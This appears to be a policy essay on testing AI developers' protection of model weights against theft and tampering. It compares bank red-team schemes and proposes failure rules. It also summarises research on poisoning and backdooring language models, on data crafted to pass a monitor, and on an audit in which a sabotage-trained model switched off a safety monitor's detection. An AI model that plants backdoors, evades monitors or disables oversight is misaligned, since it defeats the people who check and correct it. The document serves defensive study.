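The paperwork is too slow for an AI developer with an open route to its weights. Suppose the red team testing a bank finds a serious hole at the end of the first week of a 12-week attack. The attack has 11 weeks left, the reports and the replay may take another 10, and the bank then has 8 weeks to write its plan. The plan might not be due for 29 weeks, plus however long the authority takes to check the reports. The control team gets at least weekly updates and could fix the hole sooner, but a sudden repair might alert the defenders to the test.

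### What the attestation certifies

The attestation is the closest thing a bank gets to a certificate. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Attestation Guidance* (2025) includes a template in which the authority attests that the test "was conducted in accordance with the requirements". The attestation then lists the dates, the length of the attack, the banking functions in scope and the documents the authority examined. It must also disclose any functions in scope that the red team didn't test and, for tests under DORA, whether the bank used its own employees as attackers.

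The attestation template has no space for how far the red team got or whether anyone noticed it. If the red team captured every flag at one bank and was stopped at the first login at another, the two attestations could be identical apart from the dates and scope. The attestation's main purpose is to spare a bank operating in several countries from repeating the test for each authority, which only requires showing that the test was genuine.

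It also doesn't show that the bank has fixed anything, because the authority issues it after approving the repair plan, which may take many months to carry out. The ECB describes the tests as "snapshots rather than comprehensive assessments". Similarly, an AI developer could truthfully announce that it had "completed a government red-team exercise" even if the red team had stolen the weights.

A bank can still lose its attestation for spoiling the test, though not for being easy to break into. The test manager may invalidate a test if there is a strong indication of foul play, if somebody compromises its secrecy, or if the hired testers repeatedly fall short of the required standard. This makes sense because the authority can learn from a bad result but not from a rigged one. Tests of weight protection should have a separate "invalid" outcome for the same reason.

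### The Bank of England's version

The UK's equivalent is CBEST, which began in 2014, according to the Bank of England's *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments*. Malta's financial regulator, the MFSA, compared TIBER-EU with four schemes from outside the EU in *Comparing the TIBER-EU Framework with Other Established Non-EU TLPT Frameworks*. It found that CBEST and a Canadian scheme were the most similar to TIBER-EU, partly because regulators lead both, and that schemes in Hong Kong and Singapore give the authorities a smaller role.

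The Bank of England's *CBEST Implementation Guide* also describes CBEST as "not a pass/fail test", but the test involves supervisors much more closely. They belong to the regulator's team for the test, and the regulator uses the results to form its own view of the firm's security. After the attack, the testers also score how well the firm detected and responded to it, though the firm doesn't have to reach a set score. The firm can't vet these scores before the regulator receives them.

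The regulator then tracks the repairs for six to 12 months, or longer if necessary, and the firm must formally confirm when each one is complete. This puts more pressure on the firm to finish the work than TIBER-EU does, where the supervisor "might follow up" on the results. It could also make staff more guarded during the test. Outsiders can't easily tell whether it does, because both schemes keep individual firms' results secret.

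### What the tests found

The Bank of England publishes an anonymous summary of each round. Its *2025 CBEST Thematic* covers 13 assessments and counts 469 successful tactics, or about 36 per assessment. Many of the weaknesses were basic. Staff kept passwords in spreadsheets and open file shares, administrators had more access than they needed, and some help desks barely checked who was asking for help. The Bank doesn't report how many of the 13 firms had each weakness.

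Some of the findings apply directly to weight theft. The 2025 summary and the Bank of England's *2024 CBEST Thematic* (2024) both list poor detection of data leaving the network as a common weakness. In 2024 the regulators also found firms that had detected the red team but couldn't contain it, as happens to the sample developer between hours 55 and 58. The Bank of England's *2023 CBEST Thematic* (2023) mentions inconsistent protection of backups, which for an AI developer could include a full copy of the model.

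The 2023 and 2024 summaries omit the number of assessments, so they can't show whether firms are improving. Even a fall in the number of successful tactics could be due to either better defences or a less inventive red team.

### Whether anyone fixes the findings

None of the three summaries reports how many findings firms fixed. Several weaknesses appear in all three years, including excessive access rights, badly stored passwords and poorly separated networks, and in 2023 the regulators called network weaknesses "a recurring issue". This repetition is weak evidence that firms ignore their findings, because each summary covers whichever firms took part in that round, and the same mistakes could be appearing at firms that no one had tested before.

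The US military provides more direct evidence. In 2020, the Defense Department's inspector general (DoD OIG) checked what had happened to vulnerabilities found by the department's own red teams. Parts of the department had not consistently fixed them or entered the unfixed ones in their action plans. This included vulnerabilities from an earlier audit, even though the department had agreed with all of that audit's recommendations. Nextgov's *DOD’s Inconsistent Mitigation of Cyber Vulnerabilities Is a Waste, Pentagon’s Watchdog Says* (2020) dates the earlier audit to eight years before.

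The public summary of the 2020 audit doesn't give the number of vulnerabilities left open, so the size of the problem is unclear. After the audit, the Joint Staff agreed to require units to address red-team findings and report what they had done. But an earlier promise to make repairs had failed, so it would be unwise to rely on an AI developer's promise alone.

The inspector general uses a stricter test for its own recommendations. The DoW OIG (2026), as the office is now called, counts a recommendation as "open" while managers have only agreed to it or proposed a solution, and as "closed" once the office has verified that they carried out the correction. Organisers of a weight protection test could adopt this rule almost unchanged, with the red team verifying the fixes.

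### The Pentagon drops its pass mark

The Defense Department has also moved away from pass marks when it inspects its own networks. On 1 March 2024 it replaced its Command Cyber Readiness Inspections with Cyber Operational Readiness Assessments. JFHQ-DODIN, the military command that defends the department's networks and runs the programme, described this as a shift from an "inspection compliance mindset" to one focused on operational readiness (JFHQ-DODIN, 2024). In slides from that June, it described the task as "Replace the numerical score and pass/fail with risk" and called the old pass mark "an arbitrary line" (JFHQ-DODIN, 2024).

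Officials gave two practical reasons, and the first was speed. In DefenseScoop's *Pentagon shifting to new model for assessing network readiness* (2024), Nicholas DePatto, the command's inspections branch chief, said that attackers were probably already exploiting flaws the department didn't know about, and that assessors needed to be able to shift their attention to new ones. The second was that commands prepared for inspections and might relax afterwards. According to GovCIO Media & Research's *DOD Has a New Cyber Resiliency Assessment Program*, the programme's leaders wanted people to behave as if an assessment were always under way.

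The new system still grades networks, on a five-level scale from very low to very high risk, but it has overrides that prevent good results elsewhere from hiding a serious weakness. If assessors find a flaw at the network's outer boundary that matches one of the command's key indicators of risk, the risk rating rises by two levels, for example from moderate to very high. A similar flaw inside the network raises it by one. If a network passes 95 of 100 checks but one of the five failures is such a flaw at the boundary, a simple score would be 95%, but the override could rate the network very high risk.

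The command also designed its risk measures to support decisions about disconnecting a network, so the department can still act on a single finding even though it dropped the pass mark. This part of the design would suit tests of weight protection well.

The case is weaker evidence that removing pass marks improves security. The assessments are inspections that don't include a full staged attack. The favourable descriptions all come from the people running the programme, who explained why they expected it to work better but gave no results. One change could even slow repairs, because assessors no longer have to return for an immediate follow-up and can visit another command instead. That may be a better use of their time, but it leaves the first command's fixes unchecked for longer.

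### What findings do better than a grade

The main advantage of reporting findings is that it gives the people under attack less reason to resist the test. If each captured flag counted towards a failing grade, the control team would have a strong reason to refuse the red team a leg-up. Without a grade, a leg-up mostly means some extra work for the bank afterwards, and it may reveal a weakness that the bank would otherwise have missed.

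Reporting findings instead of a verdict also helps the replay, because a defender who dismissed an alert is more likely to explain why if the answer doesn't decide whether the company failed. The defender may have dismissed it because the same alarm had gone off wrongly 30 times that week, which wouldn't be in any log of the attack.

Reporting findings should also reduce arguments over scenarios, which was one of the NRC's reasons for dropping its labels in 2026, but it can't end them. A bank still gains from an easy test because it pays for its repairs and its supervisor reads the repair plan. Under the EU rules, the bank's control team also chooses the scenarios, and the bank decides which functions to include, although the authority has to approve the scope.

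### What a list of findings can't do

An official can't tell from a list of findings alone when to act. Suppose a developer is about to train a more dangerous model, and the red team has reported 36 weaknesses in the cluster that will hold it. The official can't use that list to judge whether training can go ahead unless someone decided beforehand which weaknesses would stop it. Bank supervisors can use their ordinary powers to make this decision, but officials running a voluntary exercise with an AI developer have no such powers.

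Findings also make it hard to compare companies. At one developer, a red team might steal the weights through an unlocked backup server on the second day and report three weaknesses. At another, it might spend 12 weeks getting through several layers of defense, report 30 weaknesses and never reach the weights. The second developer is much safer, even though its list is ten times as long.

A long list can also bury the finding that matters most. Under TIBER-EU, the bank writes the summary, and a sentence such as "testers obtained elevated access to a storage environment" could describe the loss of everything stored there. The test manager, who has seen both full reports, must approve the summary, which limits how much the bank can play down. But someone who reads only the summary depends on the test manager to notice when a finding is understated.

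A bank can tolerate these drawbacks because it can often recover from an attack by restoring data or reversing payments. They are more serious for model weights, which nobody can recall once they are stolen.

### A mixed rule

Organisers can keep most of the benefits of reporting findings while also setting a few conditions that always count as failure. Everything else the red team discovers becomes a finding with a grade and a deadline.

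The failure conditions should be few and specific enough that a referee can apply them from the record. Two are enough to start with for weight theft. The developer fails if enough data for a usable copy leaves its control by any route. It also fails if the red team can read the decrypted weights and switch off every limit on exporting them, because the team could then export a full copy. The organisers have to write the size of a usable copy into the first condition before the test begins.

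The grades below are one possible scheme. The deadlines run from the day the organisers report the weakness, even if the final paperwork isn't finished.

| Grade | What the weakness does | Temporary protection | Full repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Gives an attacker the decrypted weights, or removes the last barrier to exporting them | 48 hours | 30 days |
| High | Defeats one of several barriers, or seriously delays the defenders | 7 days | 60 days |
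| Moderate | Helps an attacker without defeating a barrier | None required | 180 days |

A finding closes only after the red team has attacked the repair and failed to get past it. In its 2025 summary, the Bank of England similarly advises firms to check both that a fix is in place and that it works. If a critical finding is still open after 30 days, the developer fails the whole test. This deadline gives officials the trigger that a plain list of findings lacks, and it lets a developer that lost a stage of the exercise avoid failing by repairing the weakness quickly. A developer that had already met one of the two failure conditions would still fail.

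The 48-hour deadline can conflict with the secrecy of the exercise. If a critical weakness appears in the third week, the organisers should let the developer protect the weights at once, even if this reveals the test to its defenders. A real attacker could use the same weakness to steal the weights, which can't be undone, whereas the organisers can restart the exercise later by giving the testers a leg-up.

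Organisers would also have to agree with the developer beforehand on what happens after a failure, because a failure with no agreed consequence would be just another finding. The developer might have to move the weights to a more isolated network, or delay training its next model until it passes a second test.

This rule would bring back some haggling. A developer would have reason to argue for a higher minimum size for a usable copy, and for rating a critical weakness as only high. The first argument would at least end before the attack starts. The organisers could appoint a referee to settle the second, someone who works for neither the developer nor the agency that supplied the red team. A developer might still prefer a plain list of findings and decline to take part in anything stricter, which is a drawback while the exercises are voluntary.

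### Three findings from the sample exercise

The sample exercise's timeline doesn't show why the defences failed, so the causes in these three findings are invented. The fields are based on those in an EU remediation plan, with a final row for closing the finding.

| | Finding 1 | Finding 2 | Finding 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | One administrator's login let the red team read the weights 20 hours after obtaining it | The export ran for 3 hours and moved 270 GB before an alert reached the defenders | The defenders took another 3 hours to cut the connection, while a further 270 GB left |
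| Root cause | Administrators had permanent access and needed nobody's approval | The alarm checked daily totals of outgoing data and ignored the hourly rate | The analyst on duty had no authority to disconnect the servers |
| Grade | Critical | High | High |
| Risk if left alone | Anyone who steals one login can read the model | A thief can take a compressed copy before anyone knows | An early alert may not save the weights |
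| Repair | End permanent access within 48 hours; require a second person's approval within 30 days | Have staff check hourly traffic by hand within 7 days; install an alarm on the hourly rate within 60 days | Put a manager with authority on every shift within 7 days; give analysts the authority within 60 days |
| Person responsible | Head of infrastructure | Head of monitoring | Head of incident response |
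| Closed when | A red team with such a login fails to read the weights in 40 hours | An alert arrives within 1 hour in each of 20 unannounced exports of dummy data | The defenders cut the connection within 30 minutes of an alert, including at night and at weekends |

If the organisers had set the threshold for a usable copy at 500 gigabytes, the developer failed at about hour 57.6. If they had set it at the full terabyte, the developer didn't fail on that condition, but it could still fail on the second if the stolen login also controlled the export limits. The three findings and their deadlines are the same either way, so the engineers can start work while officials debate the threshold.

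The second and third repairs need to go together. At 200 megabits per second, faster containment alone would end the transfer after 3.5 hours instead of 6, but 315 gigabytes would still leave. With only a faster alert, 360 gigabytes would leave. With both, the defenders would cut the connection after 1.5 hours and 135 gigabytes, just short of the 144-gigabyte copy. A thief with a faster connection could still get the whole copy out before the cutoff, so the developer would also need to cap the export rate.

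## Tampering as a separate way to fail

All three findings from the sample exercise are about theft, but from hour 50 the red team could also write to the weights. If it had changed a few of them and exported nothing, the developer would still have passed under any rule that counts only data export as a failure, and its customers might soon have been using a model that someone else had altered.

Security specialists call protection against unauthorised changes "integrity" and protection against theft "confidentiality". *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) argues that governments and developers have paid too little attention to integrity, which has no equivalent of RAND's security levels. Nuclear regulators similarly distinguish sabotage from theft.

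An attacker might make a model perform worse, which ordinary performance tests usually reveal. A more ambitious attacker might make the model serve his interests by planting a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. A coding model with a backdoor could write secure code for most customers but insecure code whenever it recognised a government project. Banerjee and Aarne also worry about models that pursue an attacker's interests all the time, without a trigger. They thought models at the time couldn't yet do this but might be able to soon.

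### Three targets and how to score them

An attacker can change the stored weights, the training data, or the code that trains and releases the model. A test can score all three with a marker, a small, harmless change that the organisers can recognise later.

| Target | Write access gained | Marker placed | Marker undetected at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored weights | The red team can overwrite a weight file | It changes the last digit of a few weights in a test copy | The developer approves that copy for use |
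| Training data | It can add or edit documents in a training set | It adds a document containing a made-up word | The developer approves a model trained on that document |
| Training or release code | It can change code that the developer runs | It adds a line that writes a code word to a log | The developer uses that code to produce an approved model |

The developer should send a duplicate model through its normal release process, and the organisers should stop it just before it reaches customers. The organisers also need a sealed list of every marker so they can remove them all afterwards.

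It is sensible to count write access to stored weights as a failure, because very few people need to change them. This criterion doesn't work for data from the public web, since anyone can publish a page that a developer might collect. RAND gave this lack of control over training data as one reason for concentrating on weights. For public data, the test should count a failure when a marked document gets through the developer's filters and into the training set. Later in training, developers use smaller, mostly private datasets to shape how the model behaves. Attackers usually need inside access to change those datasets, so write access is a more useful failure criterion for them than for public data.

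Engineers change training code as part of their daily work, so if the red team is playing an insider, the organisers should score whether it gets a change into a release without the required approval.

Changing the last digit of a few weights does not affect what the model does, so it tests only the checks on the file. To test whether auditors can find a hidden behaviour, the organisers could give them a separate copy of the model trained to do something harmless, such as reply to a particular phrase with a nonsense word.

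### Less data, more time

Someone tampering with a model may need to send in only a few megabytes, whereas a thief has to get hundreds of gigabytes out. Thresholds based on the size of a usable copy therefore don't apply to tampering, and a cap on outgoing data doesn't help against it.

The developer can undo tampering if it finds the change before release and still has a clean copy, so the deadline for detection is the release, not the end of any export. If the sample developer planned to release its model 30 days after the first foothold, it would have almost 28 days to find a change made at hour 50, whereas it had only 5.6 hours to stop the export of a 4-bit copy. A nightly check is nearly useless against that export but could be very good against tampering.

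"Release" has to include the first serious use inside the company. Staff may work with a model for weeks before customers get it. Banerjee and Aarne also point out that a compromised model can pass its hidden loyalties to its successors through the training data it writes. Restoring a clean copy later repairs the model, but it doesn't fix the work the compromised copy has already done. In Banerjee and Aarne's fictional scenario, a developer learns after nine months that its coding agent has been adding flaws to customers' software, and nobody can tell which code is safe.

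Each extra backup gives a thief another target, but a backup that the attacker can't write to lets the developer restore the weights after tampering. A developer worried about both threats could keep one or two encrypted copies offline. At least one has to be older than the break-in. The median intruder in Mandiant's espionage cases went unnoticed for 122 days, so a developer that deletes its copies after 90 days might have only copies made after the break-in.

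Restoring a copy is also safer than repairing an altered model. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026), a review of the security of AI-written software, finds that backdoors are even harder to remove than to find. It calls for removal methods that provide verifiable evidence that the backdoor is gone.

Repairing a model can be expensive if an attacker has poisoned its training data, which means planting data to change the model's behaviour. Suppose a training run lasts 90 days, the poison enters on day 20 and the developer finds it on day 80. The developer has to go back to the copy of the model saved on day 20 and repeat 60 days of training. If the whole run cost $78 million, as GPT-4's reportedly did, and the cost was spread evenly, repeating them would cost $52 million.

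### How little poison is enough

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., October 2025) tested researchers' earlier assumption that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models hard to poison. The team, from Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and other institutions, trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. They added 100, 250 or 500 documents to the training data, designed to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

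Planting 100 documents wasn't enough, but planting 250 worked at every model size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. Those 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the largest model's training data. If an attacker instead needed 0.1% of that data, a share used in earlier research, they would have to plant about 620 times as much.

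Souly and colleagues further trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to obey harmful requests after a trigger. Again, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data, even when the clean data increased from 1,000 examples to 100,000.

These results don't show that 250 documents would compromise a product. Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and the largest model was small compared with current ones. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether backdoors from early training would survive later safety training. In a separate experiment, further training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor. Counting a marked document in the training set as a failure is therefore cautious, because some real poison that got that far would have no effect on the finished model.

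Filters have to be extremely good to keep so few documents out. Banerjee and Aarne imagine a model trained on 100 trillion tokens, with a filter that catches 99.9% of poisoned text. If 250 documents are still enough at that size, which nobody has shown, the attacker needs to plant 250,000 for 250 to get through. They estimate that 250,000 documents would contain 287 million tokens, or 0.00029% of the training data. They assume shorter documents than the experiment used; at the experiment's average length, the share would be 0.00042%. A test should therefore report how many marked documents got through as well as the percentage the filter caught.

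### Data that looks harmless

Some harmful data also looks innocent. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) told a Claude model to write training data that would make a small research model misbehave but would pass a monitor similar to the ones Anthropic uses in production. Claude could practise against the monitor, and after enough attempts it succeeded, mostly through fiction and role-play. The researchers deliberately set up the test to favour Claude. A real attacker might not be able to practise against the monitor, and Anthropic has other defences. The researchers never deployed the resulting models.

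A developer might instead test a suspicious batch of data by training a model on it and looking for bad behaviour. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found that this test can miss a backdoor. They told a model to answer only in German and had it produce 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A second copy of the model, trained only on these lists, never answered in German. But a copy trained on these lists and 100,000 clean lists written for other users answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never when it didn't.

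The researchers' explanation is that the poisoned lists alone don't show the model whether the German comes from the task or from the name. The clean lists contain the same task without the name, so the model learns to connect the German with "Michael". The results fit this explanation, since the German disappeared when the researchers removed the names or replaced all the clean lists with general instructions.

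The effect was weaker for a more worrying behaviour. Clarke and colleagues trained a model on examples of cheating on tasks, each with an instruction that asked only for a passing grade. When they trained on the cheating examples alone, 6.7% of the model's answers under that instruction were misaligned, compared with 4.3% before training. When clean examples made up 80% of the data, the figure was 15.7%. The language models in the study had at most 8 billion weights, and nearly all the experiments used a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights. The researchers didn't test the effect when training from scratch.

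Still, it is a good reason not to approve each dataset separately and assume that the mixture is safe. If organisers want to test a developer's defences against hidden behaviours, the auditors should examine a model trained on the final mixture.

### Looking for changes in the finished model

Crude damage to stored weights is easy to find. Developers routinely save copies during training and record how well each one predicts text, so Banerjee and Aarne expect random changes to show up as a sudden rise in errors. They are more concerned about an attacker who trains a poisoned model elsewhere and swaps it for the real one, because the replacement could perform just as well.

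In theory, inspecting the weights may not help either. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) proves that for one class of networks, a malicious trainer can plant a backdoor that leaves the model statistically almost the same as a clean one. Someone who knows the secret input can confirm the backdoor with two queries. Because the proof covers only that class, auditors may do better on the models that companies sell.

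Audits offer some encouraging evidence. In January 2026, Anthropic tested whether an audit before release could catch a model trained to sabotage its work, and published transcripts in which the sabotage was obvious. In one, the model was asked to repair a safety monitor and instead switched off its detection functions. But the researchers had trained the model to sabotage openly, which they named as the main limitation of the work. An attacker would presumably train a model to sabotage subtly.

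Changes to code can be hard to find too. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of April 2026* (2026) summarises a study of 11 sabotaged research codebases in which the best AI auditor had an AUROC of 0.77, meaning it would rate a sabotaged example as more suspicious than an honest one 77% of the time. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. People working with AI help did slightly worse. Newer models may be better at both finding and hiding sabotage.

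### Checks that a red team can attack

Tampering is hard to find by looking at the result, so developers also need to control who can make changes and record what those people change. A red team can attack four of these controls directly.

To sign its weights, the developer computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if even one weight changes, and signs it with a secret key. Servers compare the file's hash with the signed one before loading the weights, and again from time to time. The red team can replace the file with a marked copy and see whether a server accepts it. It should also try to get the signing key, which would let it sign its own version.

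This works best for a finished model, because the weights change constantly during training and there is no fixed fingerprint to compare them with. Fine-tuning creates a similar problem, according to *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025), because the developer has to measure and sign the altered parts again each time. A valid signature also doesn't mean the model is safe, because if the training data was poisoned, the developer will sign a poisoned model.

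**Records of origin** show where the data came from and what the developer did to it. *Trustworthy AI LLM Scalability Risk Index (LSRI)* (2026) suggests entering a fingerprint of each dataset, before training starts, in a log that nobody can edit afterwards. The red team can then alter a dataset and see whether the developer notices the mismatch. But there is still no efficient way to prove cryptographically that a particular model came from a particular dataset, even if the dataset is clean and the model is signed. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) adds that knowing a model's origin doesn't prove that it behaves well.

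**Two-person approval.** Banerjee and Aarne want more than one person to approve each deployment and each change to a dataset. The red team can try to release a marked version with one stolen login, or ask a second employee to approve it and see whether he looks at the change first. This control would do the most to limit what the sample team could do with its single login, as long as an administrator can't switch it off.

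**Rebuilding from known inputs.** The developer repeats part of the training from a saved copy, using the recorded data and settings, and checks whether it gets the same weights. The results rarely match exactly, because small rounding differences between runs add up. Banerjee and Aarne call for more research on training runs that auditors can repeat exactly. Saving the weights after every update is also impractical, since 100,000 updates to a 1-terabyte model would take 100 petabytes of storage.

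A developer could instead save 100 copies and rerun a few of the stretches between them. If an attacker altered the training code during one stretch, rerunning five at random would have only a 5% chance of including it. A rebuild also can't reveal poison that was already in the recorded data, because it would reproduce the poisoned model.

Developers can test their own filters in a similar way between exercises. Banerjee and Aarne suggest planting samples that the filters should catch. If these start getting through, somebody may have tampered with the filters.

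### What the security levels cover

A developer could meet RAND's definition of SL3 or SL4 without signing its weights, because the levels cover only theft. Many of RAND's measures should still help against tampering, since an attacker who can't reach the weights can't change them, but others won't. For example, software that lets staff use a model without copying it doesn't necessarily stop someone from replacing the file.

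The draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues does cover tampering. It requires cryptographic signatures on all code that runs on the chips in a weight enclave, and it bans interactive programming there. At least one of the two people who approve an operation on the weights must have the highest level of vetting. Outside data must stay in a physically separate area until it passes automated screening, and people review what the screening flags. The developer must also record which version of the screening software checked each dataset, so it can recheck old data when the software improves.

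Thiergart and colleagues admit that the best available screening is "insufficient against sophisticated adversaries" and list the problem as an open question. A developer could therefore follow the draft and still let a marked document through.

Developers have begun to make claims about tampering that a test could check. In August, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argued separately that "risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low", and listed weight security and reviews of code changes among the company's safeguards. A red team could test both safeguards by trying to get a marker past them.

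Banerjee and Aarne recommend that the government organise such tests, in which intelligence agency teams would attack the developers' infrastructure and private machine learning security companies would try to poison the developers' models. Splitting the work makes sense, because someone who is good at breaking into networks may know little about training data. But the organisers should also let the two groups work together in at least one scenario, because an attacker inside the network could read the developer's filters and then write data that gets past them.

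### Write access in the sample exercise

Under a strict integrity rule, the developer in the sample exercise failed at hour 50, when the red team gained write access to the weights. This result holds even if the organisers count only a complete 1-terabyte copy as theft, and it would have been the same if the team had exported no data.

The strict rule is fair if the same login could also sign the altered file or switch off the signature check. If another system holds the signing key and the servers reject unsigned weights, overwriting the file might only cause an outage. In that case, the organisers should let the team continue until a server loads the marked copy or the developer approves it for release.

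The exercise can't be scored under the two more lenient rules, because the team didn't place a marker. It is still concerning, because the defenders noticed nothing until the export was under way. If the team had only changed the weights, there would have been no export to set off the alarm.

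## What one pass shows about a specified attacker

The developer passed the sample exercise if the organisers count only a complete 1-terabyte copy as a loss. That pass shows that the developer can stop the attacker named in its security claim, such as the OC3 attacker in a claim of SL3 protection, only if the same team would usually fail if it tried again and is as capable as that attacker. One exercise is weak evidence that the team would usually fail and no evidence that it is as capable as the attacker.

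### How often the same team would fail

Suppose the developer would stop this team in a share p of all attempts. If the attempts are independent, the chance of stopping n in a row is p to the power n. The usual 95% lower bound is the value of p at which such a run of passes would happen only 5% of the time:

> lower bound on the pass rate = 0.05^(1/n)

| Passes in a row, with no failures | 95% lower bound on the pass rate |
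|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 22% |
| 5 | 55% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 29 | 90% |
| 59 | 95% |
| 299 | 99% |

After one pass, the developer could still be one that loses its weights in 19 out of 20 attempts, because such a developer would pass by chance 5% of the time. That rate is a bound based on this result alone, with nothing else known about the developer, so nobody has to believe the developer's protection is that weak.

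Human red teams are too slow to complete the number of exercises in the lower rows of this table. If each exercise lasted 12 weeks, as the attack phase of a European bank test does, 59 in a row would take more than 13 years.

### Why repeated tests share blind spots

The table assumes that attempts are independent, but repeated attacks by one team rarely are. Suppose a developer has a forgotten backup server that 30% of professional teams would find and the other 70% would miss however often they tried. If one team attacks 59 times, there is a 70% chance that every attack fails. The table would then give the developer a pass rate of at least 95%, although the true rate against a randomly chosen team is 70%. If 59 different teams attacked once each, the chance that they all missed the server would be less than one in a billion.

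Changing the team therefore helps more than repeating the attack, but different teams still learn from the same courses, use many of the same tools and work under the same rules. If the rules forbid bribing staff, 59 passes provide no evidence about whether bribery would work.

The developer also changes between tests. It repairs what each team finds, so the next team attacks a different system. The defenders may stay unusually alert for a few weeks after an exercise, and a second test in that period could make them look better than they normally are.

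### How far one result should change an official's mind

Officials rarely start from nothing, since they may have read the developer's designs or its audit reports. Bayes' rule combines what they already believe with the new result. Suppose an official thinks a developer is equally likely to have a strong defence, which would stop this red team 95% of the time, or a weak one, which would stop it 60% of the time. After a pass, the chance that the defence is strong is:

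> 0.5 × 0.95 / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.60) = 61%

After a failure it is:

> 0.5 × 0.05 / (0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.40) = 11%

A failure changes the official's opinion much more than a pass does, because a weak defence fails eight times as often as a strong one, while a strong defence passes only about 1.6 times as often as a weak one. One pass raises the predicted chance of stopping the same team next time only from 77.5% to 81.5%. The official would need seven independent passes to be more than 95% confident that the defence is strong.

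An official's confidence after a pass depends heavily on their confidence before the test. An official who gave the developer only a 10% chance of having a strong defence would raise that to 15% after a pass.

How much a pass shows also depends on how good the red team is. Suppose we start out thinking a defence is equally likely to be strong or weak. If the team fails against 99% of strong defences and 97% of weak ones, a pass raises the probability that the defence is strong from 50% to only 50.5%. If the team fails against 90% of strong defences but only 20% of weak ones, a pass raises it to 82%. Organisers should therefore report how the team has done elsewhere. A pass against a team that took dummy weights from four of the last five developers is much stronger evidence than a pass against a team that has never succeeded.

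A narrow pass can even count against the developer. Suppose a strong defence passes narrowly 5% of the time and comfortably 90%, while a weak one passes narrowly 20% of the time and comfortably 40%. A comfortable pass then raises the chance that the defence is strong from 50% to 69%, while a narrow pass lowers it to 20%. The sample developer cut off the export with five hours to spare, after more than half the file had already left, which looks like a narrow pass.

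All these percentages are invented, and no organiser has measured the real ones. The exercise is still useful because an official has to estimate how often a weak defence would pass, a step that is easy to forget when the result is good.

### An attacker who can choose the route

A red team usually tries a few routes to the weights, and a real attacker may know of others. Suppose a developer has ten routes to protect and the red team tested one, which held. If each of the other nine has an independent 90% chance of holding, the chance that all nine hold is 0.9^9, or about 39%, which leaves a 61% chance that at least one fails.

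An attacker who picked an untested route at random would find it open 10% of the time. An attacker who scouts the developer first and can recognise an open route succeeds whenever there is one. Most serious attackers would scout, so the 61% chance that at least one route is open is the more relevant figure. For a 95% chance that all nine routes hold, each would need to hold 99.4% of the time.

Real routes are not independent, because the quality of a company's security staff tends to affect all of them. This mostly helps the developer. If the nine routes always held or failed together, the chance that all of them hold would be 90%. The true figure is probably between 39% and 90%, and one successful defence of one route does little to narrow that range.

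Organisers can improve the odds of finding the weakest route by letting the red team choose its own targets, or by having it spend a few days on each of several routes before concentrating on the one that seems weakest. They should also list the routes nobody tried, because readers will otherwise tend to assume that the team tried everything.

### What a real attacker has that a red team lacks

Time is the easiest difference to quantify. *Conference Report*, an account of a 1996 meeting on computer assurance, describes an experiment by Tomas Olafson and Erland Jonsson of Chalmers University of Technology. They asked students to break into a system and recorded how long it took. The times appeared to follow an exponential distribution with an average of four hours. In such a distribution, an attacker who hasn't yet succeeded is as likely to succeed in the next hour as in the first.

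If attacks on a developer followed the same pattern, the chance of holding out would shrink by the same factor every two weeks. A defence with a 95% chance of surviving a two-week test would have a 64% chance of surviving four months and a 26% chance of surviving a year, the time RAND gives an OC4 attacker.

How students attacked a 1990s system is weak evidence of what a spy agency would do. An outside team may slow down as it runs out of good ideas, or speed up as it learns the network. But a two-week pass can't support a claim about a year-long attack without an assumption about how the team's pace would change, and the organisers should say which assumption they made.

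The zero-days that a state agency may hold are harder to allow for, and AI is making such flaws easier to find. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* (2026), Anthropic's Mythos model had earlier found thousands of them in major operating systems and browsers. One flaw in the operating system OpenBSD was 27 years old, and testers who missed it could have recorded a pass at any time in those years.

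Organisers can simulate a break-in through a secret flaw by giving the team control of one internet-facing machine. The result then applies only to attackers who get that far.

Even with a bigger budget, a red team wouldn't have the supplier access that a spy agency gained years before, and it can't lawfully blackmail an engineer. It can ask an employee to play an insider, which tests how much damage an insider could do but not how likely a real employee is to accept a bribe.

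Some of these gaps are deliberate. Under the NRC's planned cap on the attackers' features, a plant would pass by beating a weaker attacker than the one the law requires it to stop.

### Whether anyone can test a security claim

*Unfalsifiability of security claims* (Herley, 2016) comes close to arguing that no test could ever confirm a security claim. Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, reasons that a break-in shows a system was insecure, but no observation can establish that a system is secure, because a break-in might happen tomorrow. He had used a six-character, lowercase password at a major online retailer for 15 years without incident. This doesn't disprove the claim that somebody will guess it, because the claim has no deadline.

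His argument is about claims that a measure is *necessary*, so the summary people sometimes give, "security claims can't be falsified", is too broad. Suppose an expert says that weights aren't secure without two-person approval. To prove the expert wrong, somebody would have to find a developer that is secure without it, and nobody can observe that a developer is secure. But one successful attack refutes a claim that a set of measures is *sufficient*, such as "These defences will stop ten professionals for four months". If the defences pass a red team's test, the claim becomes more believable but isn't proven.

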